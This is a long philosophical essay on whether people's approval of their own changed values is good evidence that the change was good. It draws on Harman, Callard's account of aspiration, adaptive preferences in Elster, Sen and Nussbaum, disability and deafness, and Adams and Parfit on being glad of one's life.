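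The box example is convincing largely because the people who opened it seem to *you* to be doing better, whereas the friends in the vampire example offer only their own delight. With the box, you are checking people's reports against your own standard, which the box has not changed. If they were all delighted but seemed to you to have become cold and idle, their delight would count for much less.

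Harman answers a different objection, that parents' gladness about their children may distort their reports. As in her earlier work, she holds that a mother's love makes such gladness reasonable even when the choice to have the child was a bad one. But the mother may then slide from "I would not wish my child away" to "my life is better for having had her". Harman therefore proposes asking the mother for her reasons. If her main reason is that she would otherwise not have this child, Cecile should discount her testimony. If she weighs what she gained against what she lost and considers how her life would otherwise have gone, Cecile can rely on it.

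This test works well for attachment but less well for changed values. A thoughtful vampire could pass it by listing the sunlight and ordinary meals he gave up, comparing them with what he gained, and concluding that he is better off. His reasons would be sincere and would not depend on attachment to any person, but he would be weighing the gains and losses by vampire values. Cecile therefore learns more from the particular gains and losses that parents describe, such as broken sleep, constant worry and the pleasure of a child's company, than from their overall verdict, because she can weigh those particulars by values she already has.

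### Acting as the person one already is

*Choosing to be changed* proposes that people should decide such questions mainly by their practical identity, the values, commitments and social roles they endorse on reflection. Its example is Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering volunteering at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She cannot know what the work will be like or how it will change her. But she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and that gives her a good reason to go, whatever the experience feels like. Someone who gives up a football match to comfort a bereaved friend reasons in much the same way, without working out which they would enjoy more.

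This seems closer to how people make serious decisions, and it lets Julia explain her choice to people it affects, such as her family. According to *Choosing to be changed*, her decision is justified however the experience changes her. If she comes home exhausted and no longer cares about medicine, she may still have been right to go.

But practical identity can justify the choice without justifying the resulting change in values. Julia had good reasons to treat the wounded, but those reasons do not make it good that she stopped caring about medicine. Endorsing an identity also does not make it a sound guide, since a loyal member of a violent movement acts from commitments that he accepts on reflection. The proposal again leaves the decision with the earlier self, whose values may be the ones that need correcting.

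Some philosophers deny that the choice must be judged by the values of one self alone. Richard Pettigrew would give weight to the values of past, present and future selves. Agnes Callard questions whether people move from old values to new ones in a single leap, and argues that they can acquire new values gradually, through what she calls aspiration.

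## The view that values can be learned: aspiration

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) argues that people can learn values by working towards them before they fully understand them. On her account, the earlier self was already trying to see what the later self sees, so a later self with different values does not simply replace the earlier one. This may make the later self's approval worth more.

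### Two students in a music class

Callard's main example concerns two students taking music appreciation. Katsafanas (2019) calls them Brad and Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Brad wants a good grade and would happily get one without learning to like music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse any shortcut that did not help her appreciate music. She does not appreciate it yet, so she promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer, or pinches herself to stay awake. She cannot explain to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get out of the class.

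Jane doesn't yet love music enough to say truthfully that she is listening because it is valuable in itself, and the grade is Brad's reason for listening, not hers. Callard therefore says that Jane acts for a *proleptic* reason, meaning one that she grasps only in part and hopes to grasp fully later. Part of it appeals to her now, but she will see the rest fully only if she becomes the person she is trying to be.

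Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, contrasts aspiration with "self-cultivation", in which people change themselves to serve a value they already have. While visiting relatives in Hungary, she decided that refusing their meat dishes made her a bad guest, so she gave up vegetarianism and tried to enjoy the food. This was self-cultivation, because she valued hospitality throughout and could say beforehand what the change was for. Her doctorate in classics was aspiration. When she began it, she could have said only that she wanted "a fulfilling life", and she translated thousands of pages and wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus partly to find out what was good about doing so.

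The same essay adapts a definition of valuing from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. To value something is to believe that it is good, respond to it emotionally, see it as a source of reasons, and regard these attitudes as warranted. This definition makes self-ratification look almost unavoidable, because people who have acquired a new value already approve of caring about what they now value, even if they regret how they came to care. Since some approval comes with any value, good or bad, Callard's account helps only if aspiration adds something to that approval.

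### The dilemma of self-creation

Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson, who denies that people can create their own values. Suppose Jane comes to love music. If this love follows from values she already had, she has only worked out what those values implied. If it does not, she acquired it by accident or through outside influence, so the change was not her own doing.

Callard argues that it only postpones the problem to say that people create values by committing themselves to things, though this is a natural reply. Joseph Raz compares taking up a goal to making a promise. A father who promises his son fireworks may then have a duty to provide them, even if the promise was unwise. Callard asks why the father made the promise. If he made it because of something he already valued, we have to ask where that value came from; otherwise, the promise was arbitrary. If we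 keep asking, we eventually reach an earlier self too young to create anything.

Callard's own solution separates two requirements. The later self must have some value that does not depend on the earlier self's values, or it has not gained a new value. The standards for one self must also depend on the standards for the other, or the change is random. These requirements conflict only if the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. Callard argues that the later self sets the standard for the earlier one. Jane's attempts to appreciate music are better or worse by the standard of the person who appreciates it, and Jane already treats herself as an imperfect version of that person. Her present desires cause her to practise, and the later self only supplies the standard for judging whether she is succeeding, so the future does not have to cause the past.

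Hartman (2019), in his review *Aspiration*, agrees that the dilemma leaves out the possibility of grasping a value partly and then more fully. Katsafanas doubts that this requires a special kind of reason, and gives his own experience as an example. He once hated running but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge. As he kept at it, running became easier, he noticed new pleasures in it, and he eventually loved it for its own sake. At every stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and only their balance changed. He adds that people seldom fully understand their goals, even in an argument with a friend.

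If Katsafanas is right, the evidence for many changes of values is better than Callard's account suggests. The runner's earlier self could check whether running cleared his mind. Someone who had yet to acquire almost all of their reasons would have much less to check.

Callard also considers whether the standard might be the value of music itself, rather than Jane's later self. She replies that pinching oneself to stay awake is normally a sign of *not* appreciating music, and that we can understand it as a response to music only in light of the appreciation it leads to. This is a reasonable way to interpret Jane's behaviour, but it doesn't show that her mature taste is sound. Jane might become a snob who admires only music that is expensive to hear. If she can be wrong about music, her approval is evidence, which other people can check, but it isn't evidence if whatever she comes to approve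 of is right by definition.

### "This was what I was after all along"

According to Callard, a person who has learned to love classical music can look back and say, "This was what I was after all along". The two believers who were converted against their will cannot say this about their new creeds, and neither can a person who accepted a vampire's bite on impulse. Jane wanted her later self's approval before she could be sure of getting it, so when it comes, it answers a question she was already asking.

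Aspiration can also fail, and this chance of disappointment makes aspirants' approval informative. Callard calls her own career as a classicist "brief and doomed". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people set out to love opera, which we will assume is worth loving, and 100 others set out to love something worthless. Half of the first group succeed, but only five of the second do, because the rest find nothing there and give up. Everyone who succeeds approves. Of the 55 people who approve, 50 chose opera, or about 91%, so approval is good evidence that the pursuit was worthwhile. If a drug had made all 200 succeed, all 200 would have approved, so their approval would not have been evidence either way.

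However, the vaguer the earlier aim, the more outcomes could seem to be what the person wanted all along. A student who wants a fulfilling life could say "this was what I was after" whether they became a monk, a soldier or a cellist. Jane's aim was narrower, since she would have refused a shortcut to the grade, and she could have been wrong about whether music would reward her.

People can also wrongly remember aspiring to a value. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's “Aspiration”*, imagines exercising early in the morning because no other time is free. She then wakes early on other days, goes in to work and finds it useful, and eventually someone calls her a morning person. She can explain what is good about getting up early, but she never set out to value it. If people reconstruct their past feelings from their present attitudes, as Bailey argues, a person like this might sincerely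 remember having aspired to value it.

Thomason also doubts that people can easily tell at the time whether they are aspiring or pretending. Someone taking up yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself that she does, perhaps because she thinks she ought to be the kind of person who enjoys yoga. Callard partly agrees. In *Philosophy Not Working for You?*, an interview in Miller's Book Review, she says that no aspiration is fully authentic and that all aspirants are in some way "pretentious". We should therefore give more weight to what people did at the time, such as refusing an easier route to the same reward, than to what they later say they were seeking.

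### When one outlook can explain the other

Two other philosophers connect old and new values through explanation. In *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative and the Philosophy of Science* (1977), Alasdair MacIntyre argues that when a person's or a tradition's way of understanding the world breaks down, the crisis ends once a new account explains both why the old beliefs were reasonable to hold and how they misled people. Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1993), argues that we can often show one moral position to be better than another without proving either from neutral premises. We can do so by examining the move from one to the other, which is a gain if the later position can explain the earlier one's failures but the earlier position cannot explain the later one's.

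Both use the rise of modern physics as a model. Aristotle's followers struggled to explain what keeps a stone moving after it leaves the hand. Later physicists held that motion continues unless something changes it, which removed the problem and showed why it had seemed so hard. Aristotelian physics had no comparable explanation of where the newer physics went wrong.

In an invented case, a man grows up in a valley where families answer every insult with violence, and later comes to believe that courts should settle quarrels. The code of honour was supposed to keep his family safe and respected, but following it keeps getting their sons killed. Defenders of the code can say only that the family was not fierce enough, though the fiercest families have lost the most sons. The man's new outlook explains the deaths better. Each family treats its own killings as answers and the other's as new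 insults, so neither sees a point at which to stop. He can also explain why the code once made sense: before there was a court, a family that never struck back would have lost its sheep.

People who still follow the code expect families that go to court to lose respect and become easy prey. If those families keep their sheep and marry their children well, the followers of the code cannot explain it. But if the judge takes bribes and the peaceful families are ruined, the code explains their ruin very well, and the man's change of mind looks like a mistake. He might approve of his new outlook in either case, but a comparison of the explanations could favour the code. That comparison relies on facts about sons and sheep that he could have recognised before he changed his mind.

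The comparison covers only the aims the two outlooks share. Suppose the man has also come to value mercy for its own sake, even when it makes his family less safe. The failures of the feud show that the code was bad at protecting people, but not that mercy matters. A defender of the code could accept the whole explanation, support the courts for safety, and still despise mercy. This is close to Williams's doubt about whether liberals and the old order ever shared an aim that liberal ideas served better.

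### The recruit to a cruel movement

Suppose a lonely young man feels his life lacks purpose, and some violent nationalists seem to have what he is missing. He reads their books, copies their manner, and makes himself attend marches that frighten him. He would refuse a uniform he had not earned. After three years he is devoted to the cause, is no longer troubled by what it does to its victims, and says this was what he was after all along. His progress feels the same to him as Jane's does to her.

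Callard answers that the gangster never aspired. In the abstract of the next chapter of her book, *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, she argues that aspiration is a kind of learning and that people cannot learn what is not there. If being a gangster has no value, nobody can aspire to become one. As Thomason reports the argument, an apparently aspiring gangster is merely ambitious, since it is hard to say what is good about being a gangster beyond wealth and power.

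Thomason worries that this makes Callard's idea of a good too moral. Motörhead's singer, Lemmy Kilmister, wanted the band to be the dirtiest rock and roll band in the world, and it could work at being louder, faster and raunchier. It's not obvious how to describe the value of that, but Thomason thinks it would be worth trying. Her objection also matters for the recruit, who may really have learned to value courage and loyalty, which are worth something, while also learning to value cruelty. Callard's answer would then apply to only part of his change.

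The answer also does little to help anyone find out whether a change was good. If only good changes count as aspiration, we have to know that the movement's values are bad before we can deny that the recruit aspired to them. Callard acknowledges in her 2017 essay that she is assuming the changes she discusses are for the better. That assumption is legitimate in an account of how people acquire values, but it means that "I aspired to this" cannot be used to test whether the values were worth acquiring.

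The recruit cannot rely on his teachers either. Callard says that aspirants cannot confidently judge their own progress and have to submit to the judgment of others. Jane can submit to a music teacher's judgment, but the recruit's judges are older members of the movement. Katsafanas observes that all of Callard's examples involve people with clear models to copy, and the recruit has those too. In her interview, Callard says that the friends who help a person to aspire can also lead that person towards corruption. The philosopher Kate Manne complains more harshly that aspiration is often an attempt to do better by "bankrupt moral values". The Point's *Enough Is Enough* quotes this complaint and rejects it, replying that readers hardly need reminding of this. That may be true of its readers, but the recruit does not think his values are bankrupt.

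Callard does hold people like the recruit responsible. According to Hartman, she thinks we may blame people for their bad values to the extent that they have culpably failed to aspire to better ones. Hartman questions whether people can be responsible for what they become if they could not properly foresee it, as aspiration requires. The recruit might likewise say that he did not know at the start what he would come to accept. That would be a weak excuse if he had seen the movement's victims before he joined.

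His approval is also weaker evidence than Jane's because he had less chance to be disappointed. Jane could drop the class, but if the movement beats people who leave, or cuts them off from everyone else they know, then most recruits will stay whether or not they find anything worth having, and most of those who stay may come to approve.

The movement also gives its members an explanation of their earlier lives. Its leaders say that the members were soft and that the enemy had deceived them. Taylor and MacIntyre would ask which failures this explains that the recruit could already recognise. It may well account for his loneliness. But if the leaders blame every doubt on softness or enemy lies, they would have said the same whatever he had doubted, so the fact that the explanation fits his doubts is no evidence for it. Taylor and MacIntyre would also ask whether anyone can explain the movement's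 appeal from outside. Often somebody can. A former member might tell him that the leaders looked for lonely people, flattered them and kept them away from their friends, and he may remember all of this happening.

Still, a person who can explain other people's mistakes may have worse values than they do. A swindler may understand exactly why his victims trusted him, while they cannot understand how he could deceive them. Comparing explanations could expose a movement's false beliefs about its enemies, but if its leaders saw the world accurately and did not care whom they hurt, the recruit would need some other reason to object to their cruelty.

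## The view that contentment can be a product of deprivation

The recruit worked hard to change his values, but people's wants can also change without effort, and sometimes without their noticing, because something they wanted turned out to be out of reach. They may then say sincerely that they are content without it. Critics of such adaptive preferences think this contentment is weak evidence that the person is well off, since the lack of anything better helped to produce it.

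### The fox who decided the grapes were sour

The standard account comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a starving fox cannot reach the grapes at the top of a trellis and declares that they are too green anyway. Elster uses the fox against utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, a fox who thinks the grapes are sour loses nothing when someone keeps them from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he will never have them, and Elster finds it hard to justify the arrangement by a preference that it produced.

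The fox does not choose this change and is unaware of it. Martha Nussbaum writes in *Women and Human Development* that this is why Elster distrusts it. Elster distinguishes it from deliberate character planning, in which people train themselves to want different things, from manipulation by someone else, and from wishful thinking, which changes how people see their situation but not what they want. The fox arguably engages in some wishful thinking too, since he has a false belief about the grapes that one bite would correct. In an epigraph to Elster's chapter, the French economist S.-C. Kolm remarks that the fox's words would be good Buddhism if he had not reached them through an illusion about the grapes.

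Elster also offers a test for distinguishing adaptation from learning. People who have learned from experience are unlikely to return to their old preference, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options change. Someone who prefers the city while living in the city, and the country while living in the country, has probably just adapted to each place.

This test lets us observe something besides approval. Suppose a girl whose village has no secondary school says at fifteen that studying would bore her. If a school opens the next year and she enrols eagerly, her earlier contentment was poor evidence that she was better off without one. But if the school opens when she is fifty, she may stay away because she has a farm to run, or because she has read nothing for thirty-five years. Her preference might then pass the test even though deprivation produced it, so the test is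 most likely to miss the adaptations that have lasted longest.

### Widows who said they were well

The economist Amartya Sen considered wishes that people never form, as well as those they give up. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he writes that deprived people may be used to inequality, unaware that society could change, or resigned to fate. It then makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies and want only what seems feasible, because this protects them from disappointment. But anyone who measures their welfare by their happiness, or by how many of their desires they fulfil, will underestimate how deprived they are.

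Sen discusses the observation that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, might not understand the question, or might answer by describing how her family was doing. Some scholars concluded that the idea of personal welfare does not apply in such societies. Sen replies that illness and undernourishment are bad for such a woman whether or not she has a view about her welfare. He adds that unequal arrangements often survive because the people they disadvantage accept them as legitimate.

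Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Nussbaum reports that nearly half of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of the widows did. None of the widows chose "indifferent", which Sen regards as the more subjective answer. Yet widows in India tend to be especially deprived of food and health care.

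The widows' acceptance of their lot may not explain all of this difference. Nussbaum suggests that privileged people who are used to being looked after may be unusually discontented when they lose the person who did it, which would raise the widowers' figure. Relatives may also have answered for some of the widows. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, point out that in Indian health surveys one member of a household may report the illnesses of another. If that happened in 1944, some of the answers show only what relatives noticed or chose to mention. Nussbaum's evidence that the widows were really in worse health is the general condition of widows, not medical examinations of the same women.

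Sen later found a similar pattern among Indian states. Kerala had the highest literacy and longevity but also the highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, with poor schools and medical services, had one of the lowest rates of reported illness. He argued that people with more education and better medical care are more able to recognise their own illnesses.

In most comparisons between individuals, however, deprived people report more illness. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a 2009 analysis of national surveys in which Indians with no education were 2.5 times as likely as those with post-secondary education to report being sick in the previous fifteen days. Their own analysis of a 2014 survey also found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness. An earlier study of Kerala alone found the reverse, with people in the highest spending group 41% more likely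 to report illness than those in the lowest.

The national results count against any claim that deprivation makes people stop complaining altogether, but they are consistent with a weaker effect. Suppose that 40 out of 100 poor people and 20 out of 100 rich people are ill. If the rich report every illness and the poor report three-quarters of theirs, a survey will record 20 sick rich people and 30 sick poor people. The poor still report more illness, even though a quarter of theirs goes unrecorded. To find out how much illness goes unreported, researchers would have to compare people's answers with medical examinations.

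In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns thinks adaptation is real but easy to exaggerate. She cites Tania Burchardt's study of people born in Britain in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education did so. She also quotes David Clark, who judges that the evidence from development studies gives "only limited support" to the adaptation argument.

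### Checking satisfaction against a list

Nussbaum agrees with Elster that satisfaction can mislead, but thinks he distrusts too many preferences. As children, many of us wanted to fly like birds, and we are probably better off for having dropped the wish. Nussbaum herself wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Most people who hope for careers in opera or professional basketball eventually adjust their hopes to what they can achieve, often without deciding to. These cases resemble the fox's, yet nobody distrusts a short man's contentment with an ordinary job just because he once dreamed of playing basketball.

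Elster was more interested in cases such as people under feudalism who stopped hoping for political equality. Nussbaum argues that he cannot explain why this is worse than giving up hope of playing basketball unless he says which goods matter most. She therefore checks people's satisfaction against a list of central capabilities, the things people should be able to do or be, such as being well nourished and safe from violence.

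Nussbaum applies this to women she met in India. Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln, did not complain when women got less pay than men for heavier work, or when her husband spent his wages on himself and left her to support the children. She saw nothing wrong with either. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband. She always thought the violence was bad, but also that women had to put up with it. Nussbaum thinks people like Jayamma have to learn first that their situation is bad and then that they have a right to something better, while Vasanti had to learn only the second.

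Nussbaum talked to severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme came to their village, they had not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards they were much less content, and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Yet they approved of the programme, and according to Nussbaum they would not have chosen to go back, even though it might seem to have harmed them if satisfaction were the measure of welfare.

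The women's approval raises the self-ratification problem again, since the programme that changed their standards also produced that approval. It is more convincing because the women learned facts as well as values. If they had always wanted their children to be healthy, learning that flies and dirty water cause disease gave them a reason to change their habits that their earlier selves could also have accepted. Their new belief that they had a right to clean water is harder to check in this way.

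Nussbaum knows that critics may accuse her of telling other women what to want. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she accepts that many women have not wanted everything on her list of capabilities, and that some still do not pursue it. She replies in part that governments should secure the capability and let people decide whether to use it. A woman who has enough to eat may still choose to fast. But this protects only her freedom to decline, and leaves open whether she declines because she thinks fasting is good or because she has learned that women should eat last.

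The philosopher Serene Khader keeps the idea of an independent standard but makes it less demanding. Robeyns quotes her 2011 definition, under which a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that did not favour basic flourishing.
3. We do not think that someone would have formed it in better conditions.

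Khader refers only to *basic* flourishing because people from different cultures are more likely to agree about it. Her definition also covers people who never had a wish to give up. The two accounts therefore classify some cases differently:

| Preference | Adaptive for Elster? | Adaptive for Khader? |
|---|---|---|
| A short man no longer wants to play professional basketball | Yes, if the change was unconscious | No, he can flourish without it |
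| A woman who has never had clean water does not want it | No, she never gave up the wish | Yes |
| A worker accepts low pay but still wants more | No | No, she has only accepted the best offer |
| An adult born deaf is glad to be deaf | No, she never gave up a wish to hear | Only if deafness is inconsistent with basic flourishing |

Khader does not think an outsider should use the definition as a checklist. A development worker who suspects a group of women have adaptive preferences should first talk with them about how those preferences affect their lives. If the suspicion still seems justified, the worker and the women should look for a way forward together. This process gives the women a chance to show that the outsider has misunderstood them.

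### Bargains and sensible adjustments

Outsiders often misunderstand other people's choices. The philosopher Uma Narayan has criticised writers who treat women in other cultures as dupes of patriarchy, when many of these women are bargaining within limits they did not choose. A woman may wear a veil that she finds hot and restrictive because she would lose her neighbours' respect without it. Her choice reflects the options she has, and she may have wanted better ones all along. Robeyns reports that Khader also warns against this mistake, and against treating practical obstacles as psychological problems and failing to recognise unfamiliar ways of flourishing.

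A woman who wears a veil because a rule leaves her few other options may truthfully say that she chose well. She can approve of that choice and still want the rule abolished. An interviewer could check by asking what she would do if nobody minded how she dressed. If she says she would stop wearing the veil, we do not need to discount her judgment, because she already agrees with the rule's critics.

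Some defenders of adaptation would let people appraise their own preferences. A man who failed as an opera singer may come to love teaching children to sing, and still be glad that he loves it while knowing he would never have tried teaching if his career had gone better. The fox might be embarrassed to learn that he thinks the grapes are sour because he can't reach them. This proposal allows for sensible adjustments without needing a list of what is good for people.

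Asking whether people still approve of a preference after learning how they acquired it works less well when their upbringing has shaped the standards by which they judge themselves. In *The Subjection of Women*, which Nussbaum quotes, Mill argues that men wanted willing obedience from women and so "put everything in practice to enslave their minds". Women learned from childhood that submission was their ideal of character. A woman brought up this way could examine her preference for obedience, learn how she acquired it, and still approve of it because she thinks obedience is a virtue. Her approval would then be another effect of the same upbringing.

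Dale Dorsey has called adaptive preferences a red herring, and a simple argument suggests that the category is unnecessary. We can say that what someone wants is bad for them without knowing how they came to want it, and the origin hardly matters if what they want is good for them. Khader's definition seems to depend mostly on its first condition, since without it the short man's preference might count as adaptive too.

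But a person's history still matters when we use their contentment as evidence. Suppose two women eat very little and say they are content. One has a full larder and has often eaten well, while the other has never had enough food. The effects on their health may be the same. But the first woman's contentment is some evidence of how she finds eating little compared with eating well, while the second woman's is almost none, because she has never been able to compare them. So even if we cannot use the category to determine what is good for people, we can use it to recognise when someone's approval is weak evidence.

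### People who are glad to be deaf

The idea of adaptive preference is most controversial when people use it to dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. Many disabled people say that they are no worse off for being disabled. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing such statements as the result of adaptation. A listener who does so has usually already assumed that disability makes a life worse, which is the point in dispute. The same reasoning would let a majority dismiss the contentment of any minority whose way of life it considered inferior.

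Howard discusses a case of Harman's in which a hearing mother must decide whether her deaf baby, Stevie, should have cochlear implants, which help deaf people perceive sound. The mother's deaf friends value belonging to the Deaf community and say that some of what it offers has no exact counterpart in hearing culture. If they could start again, they would still want their parents to forgo the implants. Harman accepts that their gladness is reasonable, but thinks that being deaf is worse than being able to hear and that what deaf people gain does "not outweigh what is lost". Howard disagrees, replying that deafness may close off some possibilities without making the remaining ones, or the new ones it opens up, any worse.

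The gladness of Stevie's mother's friends does not settle this disagreement. Stevie might well be just as glad of the implants if he grew up with them, and Howard thinks that it would be equally bad reasoning to choose the implants on that basis alone. But if we discount the deaf friends' approval because their lives shaped it, we should also discount hearing people's approval of hearing. Adaptation therefore gives us no special reason to prefer the hearing majority's view. (Studies that follow people who become disabled have measured how far their satisfaction recovers, but a recovery could mean either that they lowered their standards or that they found their new lives good.)

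The case for an independent standard is much weaker for deafness than for malnutrition in Andhra Pradesh. Nobody seriously defends malnutrition as another way to flourish, but deaf people and many medical researchers disagree even about how to tell whether an implant has succeeded. According to Howard, researchers often measure success mainly by how fluently a child speaks. Deaf advocates say success depends on whether the child can acquire language, whether through speech, signing or both. The two measures could therefore give opposite results for a child who speaks poorly but signs fluently.

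### Good for her now, but not good beforehand

Rosa Terlazzo questions whether adaptive preferences must be bad for the people who have them. She separates what is good for someone who has already adapted from what would have been good for that person before adapting. For example, a woman of seventy whose parents kept her out of school may have built her life around her household and be proud of how she runs it. If a visitor persuaded her that she should have been an engineer, she would gain a regret she could do little about, and might lose much of her pride. Running her household may be the best life for her now. It does not follow that keeping her out of school was good for her when she was seven, or that her granddaughter should stay at home too.

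This explains how we can take her contentment seriously without using it to defend what happened to her. Her approval is fairly good evidence about what suits her as she is, which is the main thing a visitor who wants to help her needs to know. It is much weaker evidence about whether it was good that she came to want this life, because her upbringing would probably have left her content whether or not it was good.

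The distinction could also be a convenient excuse for doing nothing. People who benefit from a woman's low expectations can say that it is too late for her to change. If Vasanti's neighbours had assumed that she was too used to her marriage to want anything else, they would have been wrong, because she eventually left her husband and went on to help other women report violence to the police.

### Where does the standard come from?

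Anyone who discounts contented people's approval needs a standard, other than that approval, for saying what would have been better for them. But whoever holds such a standard acquired it through an upbringing and an education that also taught them to approve of it. Nussbaum, for example, places her criticism of unjust preferences in a liberal tradition that includes Adam Smith, Kant and Mill. A defender of the old order could say that Nussbaum learned to approve of her list just as Jayamma learned to accept her wages.

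One solution would be to ask what people would want if they were well informed and free from intimidation. Nussbaum thinks their answers would largely agree with her list of central capabilities, and she counts this as some support for it. But we have to decide which conditions are fair before we ask. If we require the people answering to treat one another as equals, we have already rejected hierarchy. Nussbaum argues that any acceptable procedure of this kind contains so many moral assumptions that it becomes, in effect, another account of what is good.

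Letting deprived people choose the list of capabilities does not avoid the problem either. Robeyns notes that people who have learned to aim low may leave off capabilities they wrongly think are unattainable. Privileged people might instead include comforts that nobody needs, since, as Mill observed, lords get used to being superior just as vassals get used to being inferior.

However, if we rejected every standard that people had to learn, we would also have to reject our distrust of contentment, which is also learned. We can ask instead whether people would have adopted the standard even if it were unsound. Beliefs about food and clean water do fairly well by this test. Hungry children fall ill whatever their parents have learned to accept, and almost all parents care about that, so people who hold either view can see who was right.

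Equal pay is a harder case. Jayamma's low wages left her with less to spend on her children, and she could have recognised that loss at any time. But the claim that her employer *wronged* her depends on an idea of equality that she did not yet have and that he may have rejected. We can still believe the claim and give reasons for it. We cannot support it just by predicting that she will agree once she has learned to see things our way, since her employer could have pointed out that she already agreed with him.

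## The view that one can be glad of a life without approving its causes

A woman whose parents kept her out of school can be glad of the life she made and still think they should have sent her. Gladness in this sense is more a preference than a feeling. Harman explains it as preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise. Several philosophers think this preference can be reasonable even when the person knows the alternative would have been better. If they are right, people who are glad that their values changed may not be mistaken, but their gladness may not show that the change was an improvement.

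### Treating the later self as an expert

Harman's puzzle is that "I'll be glad I did it" seems to be a good reason to spend an evening finishing a paper, but a bad reason for a fourteen-year-old to conceive a child. The girl will love her child, and nothing will have misled her, so her gladness will be reasonable. To find the mistake, Harman states a principle that seems to lie behind such reasoning and calls it Reflection for Desires. It applies to a person who reasonably believes two things:

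1. She will later prefer that something be true, and this preference will be reasonable.
2. She will not then be in a worse position to know the facts or to judge what is valuable.

Under the principle, she should already prefer that it be true.

The principle resembles one about beliefs, a version of which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Suppose I reasonably expect that tomorrow I will be at least as well informed as I am now and will reasonably be 80% confident of rain on Saturday. Then it seems I should be 80% confident today, because I can treat my later self as an expert. Harman argues that preferences may not work this way even if beliefs do. In forming beliefs, we always aim at the truth, which stays the same, but what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love, and that changes.

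Harman's main counterexample is a fourteen-year-old girl who has already decided to conceive. The girl can predict that she will later reasonably prefer to have conceived, so the principle requires her to prefer it now. Harman thinks she should prefer to wait until she is more mature. Her later preference will be reasonable because she will love a particular child, but she does not love that child yet.

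Harman's young mother prefers the world that contains her child, though she may see quite clearly that things would have been better if she had waited. She may even accept that she would have loved another child as much and looked after it better. This answers a defender of the principle who might say that love warps a mother's judgment of what is valuable.

Harman's other counterexample is a couple who have decided against cochlear implants for their deaf baby. She assumes that deafness is worse than hearing, which Howard rejects. Bioethics Today's *The Impossibility of Regret* also finds the verdict less clear here than in the young mother's case. If deafness is no worse, the parents may prefer either option, and the example still counts against a principle that requires them to prefer the one they chose. But Harman also uses the example to argue that people can reasonably prefer an outcome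 that is worse in *every* way they should care about. The young mother's case cannot support that claim, because waiting would not have been better for the child she has. Harman's argument for it therefore depends on the disputed assumption that deafness is worse than hearing.

### Why "glad either way" is not the whole explanation

Since the girl would also be glad if she waited and had a different child, her reasoning must contain a mistake. Harman doubts that this fully explains the mistake, because someone could still draw the weaker conclusion that, if the girl will be glad either way, perhaps both choices are reasonable and she "just can't go wrong". Harman thinks this is bad reasoning too. The girl's life will go so much better if she waits that it would be unreasonable to conceive now, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see this.

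Harman applies the same diagnosis to a case in which someone's values change. A woman is considering joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She likes her tendency to challenge authority and does not mind being what other people call lazy. She expects the army to make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and to make her value these traits. Harman thinks the woman's future gladness is not a good reason to enlist, but admits that the mistake is less obvious here.

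This case shows why Reflection for Desires could not solve the self-ratification problem even if the principle were true. It applies only if the woman will be no worse at judging what is valuable after her training. But she still needs to find out whether soldiers judge the value of obedience better or worse than civilians do.

### Helen Keller and the First World War

Adams (1979), in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*, had already asked how people should regard past evils on which their lives depend. Without the First World War, he writes, his parents would probably never have met, and he would not have been born. He borrows Leibniz's example of a man who is angry with his father for marrying a woman of lower rank. The man forgets that his father would have had a different child with any other wife.

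Adams defends the goodness of God by arguing that God cannot have wronged people in allowing evils without which they would not exist, provided their lives are worth living on the whole. He then extends the argument to evils that happen after birth. At nineteen months, a fever left Helen Keller blind and deaf, and she was miserable until she learned sign language by touch when she was almost seven. She later graduated from college and seems to have had a happy life. Adams thinks the adult Keller could not reasonably have wished, even for her own benefit, that she had kept her sight and hearing. Even if that other life had been happier, it would have contained almost none of the work, friendships and struggles she cared about.

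Adams says another possible life has no "self-interest relation" to a person's actual life when it contains too little of what they care about for it to matter to them that it could have been theirs. The relation tends to be weaker the earlier the two lives diverge, and it usually weakens as the person becomes attached to the life they have. Someone who suffered a disaster ten years ago may therefore have good reason to prefer their actual life now, though they had no reason to prefer it before the disaster.

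Adams thinks that whether someone acted well generally depends most on what was preferable *before* the act. So a person who deliberately blinded a child could not defend it by pointing out that the child grew up to be glad of her life. The same applies to the clown's father.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed the young mother whom Harman later used as an example. If she waits to conceive, she will have a different child, because a different egg and sperm will join. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* notes that even a split-second delay would very probably change which sperm cell fertilised the egg. According to Harman, Parfit briefly remarks that the mother may reasonably not regret conceiving, although it would have been better to wait. Her child can likewise be glad to exist and still think that the mother should have waited.

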